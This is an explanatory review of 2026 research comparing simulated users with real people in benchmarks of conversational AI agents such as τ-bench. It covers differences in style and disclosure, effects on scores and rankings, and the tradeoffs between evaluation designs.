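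Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Liu, Yun and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks (*Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, 2026).

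| | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that were short | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages containing a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Words typed per conversation | 150 | 309 (Gemma 3) to 2,102 (GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona) for the six simulators that were chatbots told to act as users; 90 for UserLM, a model trained to imitate users | Liu and colleagues |

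Simulated users also disclosed more than real ones. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a real customer asks for help with a return and gives the name Sarah, while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date. Liu and colleagues found that simulated users said more about their relationships and plans and gave more positive feedback. An assistant talking to such a user has less need to ask questions and fewer chances to guess wrong.

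When something went wrong, people sometimes complained or blamed the agent, as in "This is ridiculous". Simulated users more often politely suggested another approach. Zhou and colleagues identified these reactions by searching all messages for typical words and phrases, so the counts include some messages unrelated to errors.

None of the three comparisons covers impatient users, who are the majority. Liu and colleagues selected real conversations with at least four user messages on one task, which excludes everyone who left after a single answer. The people in the τ-bench studies were paid to pursue someone else's goal.

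In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position and compared the user's real reply with simulated ones. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% of the time after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT pushed back 27.1% of the time after either.

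That simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant wrongly endorsed a position, the simulator disputed the answer 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. A test with such a simulator would hide many failures that real users never mention, because the simulator would prompt the assistant to correct them. But three other simulators responded to challenges and endorsements much as people did, so one simulator's faults don't necessarily apply to others.

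### Training a model to act like a user

One possible reason for the differences is that developers train chatbots to be thorough and helpful, which real users often are not. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's messages. They had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. UserLM-8b learned to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to end the conversation, which chatbots playing users rarely do, according to other research.

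UserLM-8b varied its opening messages about as much as real users did. On a measure of how rarely two openings share words, it scored 94.6%, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant in coding and mathematics tasks, scored 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did.

Naous and colleagues conclude that more realistic simulated users give a lower, more accurate estimate of performance. A lower score alone does not establish this, because a simulated user that explains the task badly would also lower the score. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues rated UserLM-8b's overall resemblance to people at 62.0 out of 100, below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. However, τ-bench tasks require the user to convey many exact details, and UserLM-8b was built to work from a general aim.

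Changing a model's instructions is easier than training a new model but may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to match how their participants had behaved. Some features of its behavior became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Researchers can also misjudge how realistic simulated users are if they rely on a model to judge them. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users a higher quality score than the reference conversations (0.851 against 0.772), partly because it favoured longer conversations with more follow-ups. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends checking both single messages and whole conversations. Faults are easier to find in a whole conversation, but the simulated assistant, rather than the simulated customer, may have caused them.

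### Can an imperfect simulator still rank models?

A simulator can be useful for comparing models even if it doesn't sound human. If it inflates every model's score by ten points, the ranking is still correct. Zhou and colleagues accept this use, describing simulators as valuable for fast, repeatable comparisons.

GPT-4o was one of the least human simulators in style. It scored 31.5 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 87.4. Yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. In *TurnFlow*, replacing the language model behind the simulated user changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%. That is small compared with the 17 points between the best and worst models, but large enough to reverse the ranking of Kimi K3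 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are less than one point apart.

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two laboratories used different simulators, a gap that large could easily exceed the real difference between their models.

An accurate average can also hide errors on individual tasks. Seshadri and colleagues selected tasks on which simulated users had succeeded 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, for an average of 50%. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to that average. But they succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at tasks where simulated users had always failed, and on only 39.0% of attempts at tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

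Chance explains part of this, because each task's difficulty rating came from five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. But chance does not explain the differences between groups of people. Participants who spoke Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%, so a single simulated customer cannot represent both groups.

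The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. People misunderstood the task or followed only part of it more often than simulated users did. A developer who relied on the simulation might work on how the agent carries out instructions, even though the larger problem was helping customers explain what they needed.

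These studies do not directly test whether simulators and people would produce the same ranking of models, because each relied mainly on one agent. The simulator's bias could favour some models over others. For instance, a simulated customer who volunteers every detail gives no advantage to a model that is good at asking for them. To check for this, researchers would need to have people and simulators each use the same competing models, then compare the two rankings.

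### Choosing between the designs

Replaying real users' messages instead of simulating users keeps the wording authentic and gives every model the same messages. However, people wrote those messages in response to another model's answers. If that model asked about the budget, the user's next message may give it, and the model being tested then receives the answer without having asked.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect with simulated conversations. They found scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, then gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. It passed 45.8% of the time. When they gave the passing model the messages from the failed conversation, it failed 54.2% of the time. When they replayed a model's own earlier conversation, the result changed only 3.6% of the time.

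| Design | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Low. One answer per task, plus grading. | High. Every model gets the same prompts. | The user never reacts, and the request is usually complete. |
| Retries with automatic feedback, as in Seq@K | Low to moderate. Up to K answers per task. | High if the grader and feedback stay the same. | The model has to fix its own mistakes, but the feedback may reveal the grading criteria and nobody gives up. |
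| Replayed logs | Low once someone has collected them. | High. The messages never change. | The wording is real, but the messages respond to another model's answers. |
| Simulated users | Moderate. The simulations for *TurnFlow*'s original 12 models cost about $300, excluding scenario writing, grading and two models run locally. | Moderate. Conversations vary between runs and with the simulator. | The user reacts, but is often too polite, forthcoming and patient. |
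| Live participants | High. Four retail tasks took each person 35 to 40 minutes. | Low. Different people behave differently. | The reactions are real, though the tasks usually are not the participants' own. |

Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the last two designs. Researchers would use simulated users to compare many models, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and then report whether the models' ranking stayed the same.

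Even with live participants, it can be unclear whether a task succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. Some had probably found an acceptable solution that the benchmark did not recognise. Others may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong order, because they could see the conversation but not the company's records.
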